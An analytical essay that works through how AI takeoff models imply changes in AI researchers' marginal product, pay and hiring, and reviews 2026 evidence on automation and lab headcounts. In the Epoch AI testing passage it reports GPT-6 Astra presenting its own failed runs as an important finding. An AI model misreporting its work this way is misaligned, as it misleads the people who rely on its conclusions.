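
A researcher's marginal product limits what a lab will pay, so every takeoff model implies something about whom labs will hire and how much they will offer, even if it leaves out pay.

### Which patterns the authors state

Most models take the number of researchers as an input rather than predicting it. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets the path of labor in advance, and METR's simpler model and the AI Futures Model also need a projection of human labor as an input. The software intelligence explosion models and Tadepalli's equations hold the human workforce fixed. These numbers are assumptions, so they aren't evidence of how many people labs will need.

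AI 2027 and Epoch AI's essay on superstar researchers do describe hiring or pay as outcomes. AI 2027 covers jobs in some detail but hardly mentions salaries. In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho predicts that top pay at AI labs will keep rising. He expects the largest gains to go to people with deep research intuition and years of management experience, and thinks $100 million a year might not be enough for them.

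Any other prediction about pay has to come from working out what one more researcher adds in each model.

### A researcher's marginal product in Tadepalli's model

Tadepalli's model is a good place to start because it covers the whole period in which AI takes over research tasks. L is the number of people, M is AI labor, a is the automated share of tasks and σ measures how easily one task replaces another. As long as all the people work on tasks that AI can't do, research output R satisfies

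R^ρ = a^(1/σ) × M^ρ + (1 − a)^(1/σ) × L^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Adding a researcher changes only the last term on the right. Differentiating both sides with respect to L gives

ρ × R^(ρ−1) × dR/dL = (1 − a)^(1/σ) × ρ × L^(ρ−1)

The two ρ factors cancel, and 1 − ρ equals 1/σ, so

marginal product = dR/dL = ((1 − a) × R/L)^(1/σ)

The lab has L/(1 − a) people for each unit of work that AI can't do. The expression in brackets is total research divided by L/(1 − a). If this ratio is well above 1, the tasks that need humans are limiting the lab's research, and adding another person helps a lot.

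Automation raises human researchers' marginal product by increasing total research, which makes the remaining human tasks scarcer relative to everything else. It also lowers their marginal product by crowding the same people onto fewer tasks, which makes those tasks less scarce. Eventually the second effect is larger.

The table assumes a lab with ten times as much AI labor as human labor. A value of 1 is what a researcher adds in a lab without AI. The "added progress" columns account for duplicated work (λ = 0.5) at a given level of software efficiency.

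| Automated share | Research output, σ = 0.61 | Marginal product, σ = 0.61 | Added progress, σ = 0.61 | Marginal product, σ = 2 | Added progress, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 65% | 6.9 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 9.9 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

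At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, a researcher's marginal product peaks at about 4.2 times that of an unassisted researcher, when AI can do 65% of the tasks. Two-thirds of the fall from that peak comes after AI can do 80% of them. If an unassisted researcher's work is worth $1 million a year to the lab, the most the lab would pay a researcher rises to about $4.2 million a year and then falls back to $1 million.

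The fall ends at 91% because the lab then has enough people to cover all the tasks that AI can't do. Beyond that point, some people go back to sharing tasks with AI, and a person adds exactly as much as one AI worker. This does little to protect salaries, since AI workers get cheaper whenever software becomes more efficient.

Labs care more about progress than about research effort, so the added-progress column is a better guide to pay. It peaks earlier, when about half the tasks are automated, and reaches only 1.7. By 80% automation, a researcher adds no more to the pace of progress than before AI arrived.

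Tadepalli limits his model to values of σ below 1. The formula for the marginal product still works above 1, but the result is less favorable to researchers. At σ = 2, the lab can make up for slow human tasks by doing more of the automated ones. The marginal product peaks at about 2.2 when AI can do only 35% of the tasks. A researcher's added progress at these values is the square root of 1 − a, so it starts to fall as soon as AI takes over the first task, and more AI labor does not raise it.

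Even within Tadepalli's range, σ changes the pattern a lot. At σ = 0.83, the top of his range, the marginal product peaks at 3.5 when AI does about 60% of the tasks. At σ = 0, it climbs to 11 just before AI does 91% of the tasks, then immediately drops to 1. A lower σ means tasks are harder to substitute for one another, which makes the peak higher and the fall later and more sudden.

### How quickly the fall would come

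The calculation so far keeps AI labor at ten times human labor while AI learns new tasks. This might describe a lab short of chips, but under Tadepalli's best guesses, AI labor grows too. The next table shows the earlier lab that starts with half its tasks automated over six doublings of software efficiency, which take about four and a half years at the recent pace.

| Doublings of efficiency | Human-only share of tasks | AI labor | Marginal product | Added progress |
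|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10L | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 21% | 20L | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 9% | 40L | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4% | 80L | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.3% | 640L | 2.3 | 0.1 |

With more AI labor, a researcher's marginal product peaks higher and falls more slowly. After four and a half years, a researcher still adds more than twice as much research as one would without AI. But by then the lab has so much research effort that this hardly affects its progress. The progress a researcher adds is already falling after the first doubling.

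Hiring also lowers each person's value to the lab. If the lab with 65% of its tasks automated doubles its staff, the marginal product falls from 4.2 to 2.5. The same increase in demand can therefore raise pay or add jobs, depending on how many people can do the remaining tasks. Tadepalli's model can't show which, because it doesn't include the supply of researchers.

### Compute-centric models

In Davidson's simple formula, R = H^(1−a) × M^a, a researcher's marginal product is

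(1 − a) × (M/H)^a

With ten times as much AI labor as human labor, it peaks at 1.6 when AI does 57% of the tasks and falls to zero at full automation. With a hundred times as much AI labor, it peaks at 8 when AI does 78% of the tasks. The full model, which uses a σ of 0.67 between tasks, behaves more like Tadepalli's.

These results fit badly with the model's inputs. Davidson assumed raises of 2% a year, which add up to about 7% over the simulation's median takeoff of 3.6 years. If researchers' value rose by 60% or more over the same period, labs would either try to hire much faster than the 25% a year he assumed or bid up salaries. His growth rates probably understate the demand for researchers in the first half of takeoff and overstate it near the end.

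The model treats researchers as interchangeable, so it gives no reason for senior people to earn more than junior ones. The pay of coders and of people who choose experiments would rise and fall together.

### Software intelligence explosion models

In the simplest explosion models, which add people and AI workers together, another person always adds one person's worth of research, but the importance of that research changes.

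At the lab with 1,000 people and AI labor equivalent to 100,000 researchers, again with λ = 0.3, one more researcher adds about 4% as much to the pace as in the same lab without AI. After five more doublings of AI labor, that falls to about 0.4%.

The cost of an AI worker also limits pay directly. Suppose the computing needed to do one researcher's work costs $500,000 a year. The lab would not pay a person more than that for the same work, and three doublings of efficiency would cut the limit to $62,500. The limit would fall more slowly if chips were scarce, because valuable research would push up the price of chips and therefore the cost of running AI workers.

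These models don't predict hiring before full automation. After that, a lab would have no reason to hire anyone just to speed up research. It could still want people to check the AI's work, take legal responsibility or deal with customers, but the equations don't include these roles.

### A model in which researchers never lose their value

Kwa's METR model gives the most favorable result for researchers, because no amount of AI work makes up for a human task left undone. A researcher's marginal product is α × R/L, where α is the weight on labor and R/L is research output per person.

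In most of Kwa's simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its level at the start of 2026. He assumes the workforce grows about 14-fold over the same period. Output per person, and so each researcher's marginal product, would therefore rise about 20- to 200-fold and not fall later.

Much of this gain disappears once you allow for ideas getting harder to find. Software in these simulations becomes at least 1,000 times more efficient. With β at 0.3, the bottom of Kwa's range, each further improvement then takes about eight times as much research, so a 20-fold rise shrinks to less than threefold. With β at 1, a researcher in 2035 would add less to the pace of progress than one does today.

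In Kwa's model, if labs paid for each input according to what it adds, staff would receive the same share of research spending however much AI automated and whatever the value of β. The weight on labor is constant, and all of it belongs to people because AI labor is never scarce.

### AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, compares OpenBrain's security in early 2026 with that of a fast-growing company of about 3,000 people. OpenBrain keeps its engineers even when AI takes over their coding in March 2027.

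However, Kokotajlo and Lifland's account of a lab's working month suggests that OpenBrain would need fewer teams by then, though they don't say so. In their account, each team does one small training run a week, and while one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment. If a lab had chips for 20 such runs at a time and its teams spent half their time coding, it would need 40 teams to keep the chips busy. If coding took almost no time, 20 teams would be enough. The lab might instead run more and smaller experiments, which would give the other 20 teams work.

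In June, people still add about five times as much progress as the entire workforce would without AI. If a tenth of the staff provide all of it, each of them adds 50 times as much as an average researcher did before. Top salaries should peak around this time, and a wide pay gap should open between the best researchers and everyone else.

The best researchers' work matters for only a few more months. They would want pay that vests within months, since the company would have little reason to keep them for years. They could also ask for more pay because working conditions get worse. In August, for example, the government wiretaps employees to catch a spy.

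Other events in the scenario would hold pay down. The White House draws up a plan to take rival companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. A researcher with only one possible employer has little bargaining power, so pay could stay far below marginal product. The security clearances introduced in May would push pay up, because they reduce the number of people OpenBrain is allowed to employ.

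### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model implies more than the other models about whom labs will hire, because in it coders and the people who choose experiments lose their value in different ways. Take a hypothetical lab whose research would be 20 times faster with unlimited coding labor. When AI can do half the coding tasks, one more coder adds 15% more to the pace of research than before automation. That coder adds 50% more when AI can do 90% of the tasks, and twice as much at 99%. Coders' value peaks just before AI can do all of their work, and it collapses once AI is also fast at the last few tasks.

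A senior researcher's value depends on whom the lab could use instead. The best of 1,000 researchers has a taste of 3.70, compared with 1 for the median researcher, so each experiment they choose gains the lab an extra 2.70. Under Kokotajlo's December settings, the hypothetical lab's experiments go about 2.1 times as fast by the time AI matches the median researcher's taste, so the same advantage is worth about 2.1 times as much.

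When AI's taste reaches the 90th percentile, the best researcher is still worth about 1.5 times as much as before AI, or more if coding has sped up further by then. That premium disappears when AI's taste matches the best researcher's. A median researcher has no advantage over AI once AI's taste reaches the median, which in this lab happens when AI can do about 95% of coding tasks.

Median pay at a lab probably depends more on coders than on people with good research taste. The AI Futures Project gives its automated coder a larger compute budget than its superhuman AI researcher, because people at AI companies currently spend more labor on coding than on choosing experiments. The typical employee's pay should therefore hold up until coding automation is nearly complete, and the best researchers should keep their pay premium for longer.

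The model can't predict how many people should choose experiments. It uses their average taste, so a lab that followed it literally would dismiss everyone except its best researcher.

### The money value of research

All these results describe what a researcher adds to research or to its pace. Pay depends on that contribution multiplied by what progress is worth to the lab:

highest pay = money value of progress × researcher's added progress

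The money value of the same research contribution has been rising because AI companies' revenue is growing. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing about 4.1-fold a year. If a researcher's work raises a lab's revenue by 0.01%, it is worth $2 million when revenue is $20 billion. A year later, at that growth rate, the same 0.01% would be worth $8.2 million. The researcher's percentage contribution would have to fall by about three-quarters within the year to keep the limit on pay unchanged.

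Growth in the value of progress can hide a large loss in researchers' importance. In the table based on Tadepalli's best guesses, the progress a researcher adds falls by almost two-thirds over three doublings of efficiency, or a little over two years. If the value of progress grew in line with revenue, at 4.1-fold a year, the limit on pay would still rise about ninefold over that period. Even in the explosion model's lab, where a researcher's contribution falls to 4% of its earlier level, a little over two years of such growth would offset the fall. Rising pay is therefore compatible with every model, at least until AI workers are cheap enough that their cost sets the limit.

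Growing markets raise some people's pay more than others'. Ho's Epoch AI essay compares pay at the 90th percentile of an occupation with the median. The ratio is 4.2 for actors, whose work can reach millions of people, and 1.4 for truck drivers. When AI reaches more users, a small advantage in research taste is worth more, so the best researchers' pay premium can grow even if nobody's skill changes. People with more common skills gain mainly through additional jobs. A widening gap between top and median pay is therefore weak evidence for any particular takeoff model.

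Ho gives two reasons to expect top pay to keep rising, one for each part of the formula. More people will use AI, and use it more heavily, which raises the value of progress. Managing many AI workers also makes a good researcher more productive, which raises the marginal product. But he notes that another superstar may add little to a lab that already has many, and in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model the value of extra researchers of the same quality drops exponentially.

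Shares of spending are a better test than salaries because the money value of research cancels out. In a lab with ten times as much AI labor as human labor and half its tasks automated, people would receive 81% of the research labor budget at σ = 0.61 but only 24% at σ = 2. To calculate these shares, an outsider would need to know what the lab spends on running AI workers for its own research, which companies rarely publish. Outsiders can more easily compare a lab's hiring of coders with its hiring of senior researchers, although job titles may change as coders become managers of AI.

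### Predictions and the evidence that would count against them

In the table, "assumed" marks an input to the model, "stated" marks an explicit prediction in the source, and "inferred" marks a consequence of the equations or the story. "Before" and "during" refer to takeoff as each model defines it. The task-based models set no starting point, so the table dates their takeoff from when AI can do about a fifth of research tasks. The pay columns leave out the rising money value of research, which would raise every entry.

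| Model | Total research headcount | Coders and senior researchers | Median pay | Top pay | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-centric | Before: up 20% a year. During: up 25% a year (assumed) | Interchangeable (assumed) | Before: little change. During: rises, then falls after AI does more than half the tasks (inferred) | Moves with median pay (inferred) | Coders' pay falls while senior researchers' pay rises |
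| Software intelligence explosion | Before: no prediction. During: no hiring to speed up research (inferred) | AI can replace both from the start (assumed) | Before: no prediction. During: falls with the cost of an AI worker (inferred) | Same as median pay (inferred) | AI can do all research, but labs still pay people far more than equivalent AI labor costs |
| Task-based: Tadepalli | Fixed (assumed) | Everyone moves to tasks AI can't do (stated) | Before: rises. During: peaks, then falls towards the value of an AI worker (inferred) | Same as median pay (inferred) | People's share of the research labor budget collapses while AI still does less than half the tasks |
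| Task-based: METR | Doubles yearly until 2029, then up 10% a year (assumed) | Interchangeable (assumed) | Research per person keeps rising (inferred) | Same as median pay (inferred) | Staff's share of research spending keeps shrinking as automation advances |
| AI 2027 | Before: the company grows quickly (stated). During: a few dismissals (stated), then little hiring (inferred) | Before: researchers manage AI teams (stated). During: engineers stay on, but soon only the best researchers contribute (stated) | Before: rises. During: loses its basis within about three months (inferred) | During: peaks around June 2027, then collapses by autumn (inferred) | A year after getting a superhuman coder, a lab still needs most of its staff to keep up its pace |
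| AI Futures Model | Grows more slowly as recruits become scarce (assumed) | AI replaces coders first and the best researchers last (stated) | Before: coders' value rises slowly. During: collapses once AI masters the last coding tasks (inferred) | Before: about doubles. During: falls to nothing when AI matches the best researcher (inferred) | A lab dismisses its coders long before AI alone can match them, and its research doesn't slow |

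Some of these observations are only possible late in takeoff. Nobody can test the explosion models' prediction until AI can do all research, or AI 2027's most distinctive claim until a superhuman coder exists. The task-based predictions can be tested earlier, but only by someone who knows what share of research AI already does.

Total headcount is the least useful of these measures. The models include people who speed up research, while an AI lab's published staff numbers also include sales, legal and support teams, which grow with the number of customers. A lab could therefore double its staff in a year without hiring any researchers.

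## How much AI research work AI does in late 2026

Most takeoff models' predictions about staff depend on the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Labs publish several similar-sounding figures, and those for Anthropic differ widely.

| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that Claude writes | over 80% | May 2026 |
| Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times as much | second quarter of 2026 |
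| Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | 26% | August 2026 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much more productive AI makes them | about 12 times | October 2026 |
| Pace at which its models improve, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times | October 2026 |

### Share of code, share of tasks and speed-up

Suppose a researcher spends four days out of ten writing code and the other six planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI writes 80% of the code, coding takes one day instead of four, including the time the researcher spends explaining what the code should do and checking it. Ten days of work now take seven, a speed-up of 1.4. The share of tasks that AI does could still be zero, since the researcher directs every step. If everyone at the lab gained as much, the lab's progress would speed up by a factor of about 1.2, assuming λ = 0.5 to account for duplicated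 work.

Checking code can also take up more of the time that AI saves. By June 2026, human review had become the main limit on Anthropic's coding, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The amount of code is an equally poor guide to speed. Thomas Kwa at METR modeled the eightfold increase, assuming that new lines of code were as good and as concise as the old ones. All his models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. A comment on Kwa's note describes an extreme case in which coding used to take half of researchers' time and every project needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding would then only double the amount of code. So an eightfold increase suggests that researchers have moved to projects that need much more code, or that many of the extra lines are worth less.

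### Epoch AI's task list

Economists usually track automation with the O*NET database of occupations, where the closest match to a researcher at an AI lab is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that occupation, analyzing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

Epoch AI wrote its own list of tasks because descriptions this broad can't show which parts of the job AI has taken over. It split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times. It also split work that needs research taste into smaller tasks, because people disagree about how well AI will do that work. It then rated each task from 0 to 5.

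| Level | Name | How people and AI share the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps, for example with looking things up |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
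| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Takeoff models treat a task as either automated or not, and an automated task in these models is closest to level 5. A task at level 4 still takes some of a person's time.

AI's share of research tasks also depends on how you weight the tasks. If AI led 15 of 60 tasks, its share would be 25% by count, but only 10% by hours if those 15 tasks took up a tenth of researchers' time.

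The list of tasks can go out of date, because AI systems may not need to write each other memos and automation creates new work for people. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho gives the example of podcast interviews. If AI wrote better questions than Epoch's staff, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The automated share of a fixed list could therefore be high while people were as busy as ever.

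Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It suggests that labs survey researchers about each task or sort their internal records of AI use by task.

### What the labs report

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is also the name of level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, and in both cases a person supervises. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the figure would be too high if they overrate AI's contribution. A threshold like this can also make a gradual change look sudden, because work counts for nothing at level 3 and in full at level 4.

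OpenAI has described a milestone instead of giving AI's share of research work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers GPT-6 Astra the intern he wanted.

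Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. That would put much of the intern's work at level 3 or 4, depending on how much the person had to do. OpenAI is still aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Outside tests of whole tasks

Independent tests show where AI agents still need human help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, a separate allowance of chips, and web access. Those researchers then reviewed the results.

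The agents did all the engineering without help. They read the literature, set up the chips, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote the papers. Reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents struggled to decide which idea was worth a week of computing and to notice when an approach had failed. Automated reviewers found many of the problems that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly didn't fix them. Each agent spent less than half of its money, and one stopped seven hours early.

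Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers who have already answered a question may be hard on a different approach to it. Labs have since released better models. But the results fit the AI Futures Model's prediction that coding will be automated before research judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' essay for AI as Normal Technology, warns that Amdahl's law will apply if such bottlenecks are hard to remove.

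Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, Ho gave AI three tasks, and it failed all of them. For example, Claude Code built a working copy of the web page for Epoch's GATE model, but the copy's economic predictions were far from the real model's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports results from a larger set of tasks that Epoch AI had by October. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work.

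A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI has automated 65% of the work, because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which would have misled anyone who read only its conclusion. In October, an Epoch AI post concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research but would claim that it could.

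In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others in November. None of the six met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

These tests may make AI look less useful than it is. Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first try. The models also did better at coding and data analysis, which are more like an AI lab's work than the graphic design and writing that Epoch's staff also do.

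### How much faster people work with AI

The best-controlled evidence on speed comes from METR's trial in early 2025, in which 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. As Language Log reports in *The effect of AI tools on coding*, tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of the time.

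In a later study with newer tools (METR 2026), developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. METR thinks AI probably did speed up developers by late 2025, and that the study may have underrepresented the people and tasks that benefit most.

Other methods show larger gains but provide weaker evidence. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the trial had been. In another analysis, METR (2026) used records of seven employees' work with Claude Code to estimate that their tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR considers this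 a rough upper limit on the gain in productivity. People use AI most on tasks it is good at, including some they would not otherwise have done.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold for AI that speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company said in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached this threshold, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR then spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data to check. In November, it estimated that the pace of progress was about twice the historical rate, which is right at the threshold.

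The estimate comes mainly from benchmark scores, including those of three models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz says the figure rose with newer models, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and about 1.9 with the unreleased models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it has lasted.

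Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own doubts. Benchmarks measure tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

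The employees' estimate of 12 comes from informal polls, and METR considers it very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had judged a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report similarly. Individuals could also gain a lot while the company gains much less. At λ = 0.3, the value that fits Eth and Davidson's guesses about full automation, a 12-fold increase in research effort would make progress only about 2.1 times as fast.

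### Where late 2026 falls on the automated-share scale

The takeoff models can also be used to estimate the automated share from the speed-up. The AI Futures Project puts AI's part of Anthropic's speed-up at 1.7, and the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's range. The next table shows how much automation each model would need to produce these speed-ups, assuming AI doesn't improve research taste. The first two rows use λ = 0.3.

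| Model | Speed-up of 1.2 | Speed-up of 1.7 | Speed-up of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's simple formula, with 100 times as much AI labor as human labor | 13% | 38% | 63% |
| Tadepalli's model, with unlimited AI labor | 21% | 50% | 68% |
| AI Futures Model, coding tasks only (the hypothetical lab) | 49% | 87% | 97% |
| METR's simpler model | 58% | 92% | 99% |

The last row is hard to believe. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026, which would speed up software progress by only 6% to 15% in his model. The share is unlikely to have risen to 92% by October, when AI agents still couldn't choose good experiments. His model probably gives labor too little weight, or AI is helping in ways the model leaves out. The AI Futures Model's 87% covers only coding, so it doesn't conflict with Claude's share of Anthropic's code.

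The first two rows are closer to Anthropic's 26% but still higher. One reason is that partial help speeds up research too. If AI halves the time a task takes, the task adds to the speed-up but may not count as work that Claude leads. The 26% is also from August, two months before the end of the period METR studied. If the share had kept growing linearly, it would have been about 34% in October and 38% in November, though two data points are a poor basis for a trend.

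A reasonable estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 is that AI can do between a quarter and a half of research tasks with a person supervising, which is about where a researcher's added progress peaks in Tadepalli's model. The speed-up alone is consistent with anything from about 15% to 65%. The share that AI can do without supervision is much smaller. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI working alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model. Other labs could be well ahead of or behind Anthropic, since none of them has given outsiders comparable data.

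## Lab headcount and hiring from 2024 to 2026

By late 2026, AI could do perhaps a quarter to half of the research tasks at Anthropic with a person supervising. None of the takeoff models has a lab stop hiring at that stage, and some assume its staff keeps growing quickly. Headcounts can therefore test what the models imply for early takeoff, but not yet for its end.

### Counting the staff

Headcount is easiest to track at OpenAI and Anthropic because AI is their whole business, while Google and Meta employ their AI researchers inside much larger companies. For Google, Epoch AI's public database *AI companies* counts the staff of Google DeepMind. Epoch warns that this makes the comparison uneven, since many people at OpenAI do support work that other parts of Google do for DeepMind. In September 2025, Epoch AI (2025) still put DeepMind's staff well above OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A total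 for Meta would also depend on which teams you include.

OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 late that year, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 over the same year. By early 2026, OpenAI had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that cited two unnamed people and is summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*. Reuters couldn't immediately verify these figures, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

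Anthropic's later headcount is less certain. Its filing for a stock market listing reported that headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and the end of September 2026, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts the staff at around 5,300. If that was the number at the end of September, Anthropic had at most about 1,060 people at the end of 2024.

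*The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (Observer, 2026) puts Anthropic's headcount at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025, while *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) puts it at 3,000. An estimate from the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs matches the higher figure, according to Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)*. But Revelio's other estimates look too high. It estimates 701 employees at the end of 2023, more than twice The Information's count, and 1,314 a year later. A fivefold increase from 1,314 would have put the company above 6,500 by September 2026.

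The lower figure also fits better with a statement in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* that the company tripled in size in a year. If it tripled to 5,300, it would have had about 1,770 employees a year earlier, and would have had to grow by 70% in about three months to reach 3,000 by December 2025.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
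| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 | The Information |
| End of 2024 | – | at most about 1,060 (calculated) | Rai; TechRadar |
| End of 2025 | – | 2,300 or 3,000 | Observer; Shibu |
| Early 2026 | 4,500 | 3,830 (Revelio estimate, probably too high) | The Decoder; Sci-Tech Today |
| Autumn 2026 | – | about 5,300 | TechRadar |
| End of 2026 | 8,000 (plan) | – | The Decoder |

Anthropic's staff has grown about 2.5-fold a year since the end of 2024. OpenAI's slightly more than doubled each year between late 2023 and early 2026, and its plan for 8,000 people would continue growth at about that rate.

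Technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's staff over about a year, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The figures come from *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, a 2026 report by Nathan Wilmers of MIT, Regina Catipon of the software company Atlassian and two Anthropic economists. Applied to the headcounts above, these shares give about 1,100 technical employees in autumn 2025 and 3,000 a year later. The research staff is smaller, because "technical" presumably includes engineers who build products.

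### Continued growth

Lab hiring so far fits the models that assume fast growth. Kwa's METR model assumes the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029, and Anthropic's technical staff grew about 2.75-fold in the latest year. AI 2027 compares OpenBrain in early 2026 with a fast-growing company of about 3,000 people, close to Anthropic's size at the time.

Davidson's growth rate of 20% to 25% a year is far lower, but it covers all the world's software researchers. One lab can double its staff by recruiting from other employers, so the headcounts of two labs don't test his number. The AI Futures Model's forecast that growth will slow as recruits become scarce is also hard to judge. Anthropic's growth sped up in 2026, to a rate of about threefold a year, if it had 2,300 people at the end of 2025, but slowed to about twofold if it had 3,000.

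Tadepalli's model holds the number of researchers fixed, but it shows why a lab at this stage would want more of them. In August 2026, AI agents in Anthropic's research organizations worked 19 hours for every hour that people worked, according to Financial Express. If an agent's hour were as productive as a person's and AI could do half the research tasks, then at σ = 0.61 one more researcher would add about four times as much research as before AI. One more agent would add only about 3% of what an unassisted researcher adds. Even if an agent's hour were a tenth as productive as a person's, the extra researcher would add 1.6 times as much as before AI.

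But revenue explains the growth just as well. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, and a company growing that fast would probably hire whichever model was right. Mint's *AI boom?* attributes the surge in hiring across AI companies to pressure to raise revenue and become profitable before a stock market listing. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would triple its international staff and expand its applied AI team fivefold by the end of the year in response to customer demand, according to Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic to Triple International Workforce Amid Soaring Global Demand for Claude AI*.

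Slower growth in the next few years wouldn't be strong evidence of automation. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a LessWrong forum post, extends the labs' staff growth to July 2033 and gets 2.4 million people at Anthropic, 1.8 million at OpenAI and 80,000 at Google DeepMind. According to the post, there is no hard limit on finding that many people by then. But the three labs together would employ about two-thirds as many people as the US technology industry does now, and their revenue would have to keep pace to pay them.

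### Sales jobs and research jobs

Much of the new hiring has little to do with research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analyzes the jobs that leading labs were advertising in early March 2026.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
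| Helping customers adopt AI (part of the sales figure), March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI was advertising about 700 jobs, based on its 21 openings for work on its own chips, which made up 3% of its listings. About 50 of the 700 were in research. That is very few for a company that planned to add 3,500 people, but a single listing can lead to many hires or none. The mix of jobs in the listings may also be very different from the mix among existing staff.

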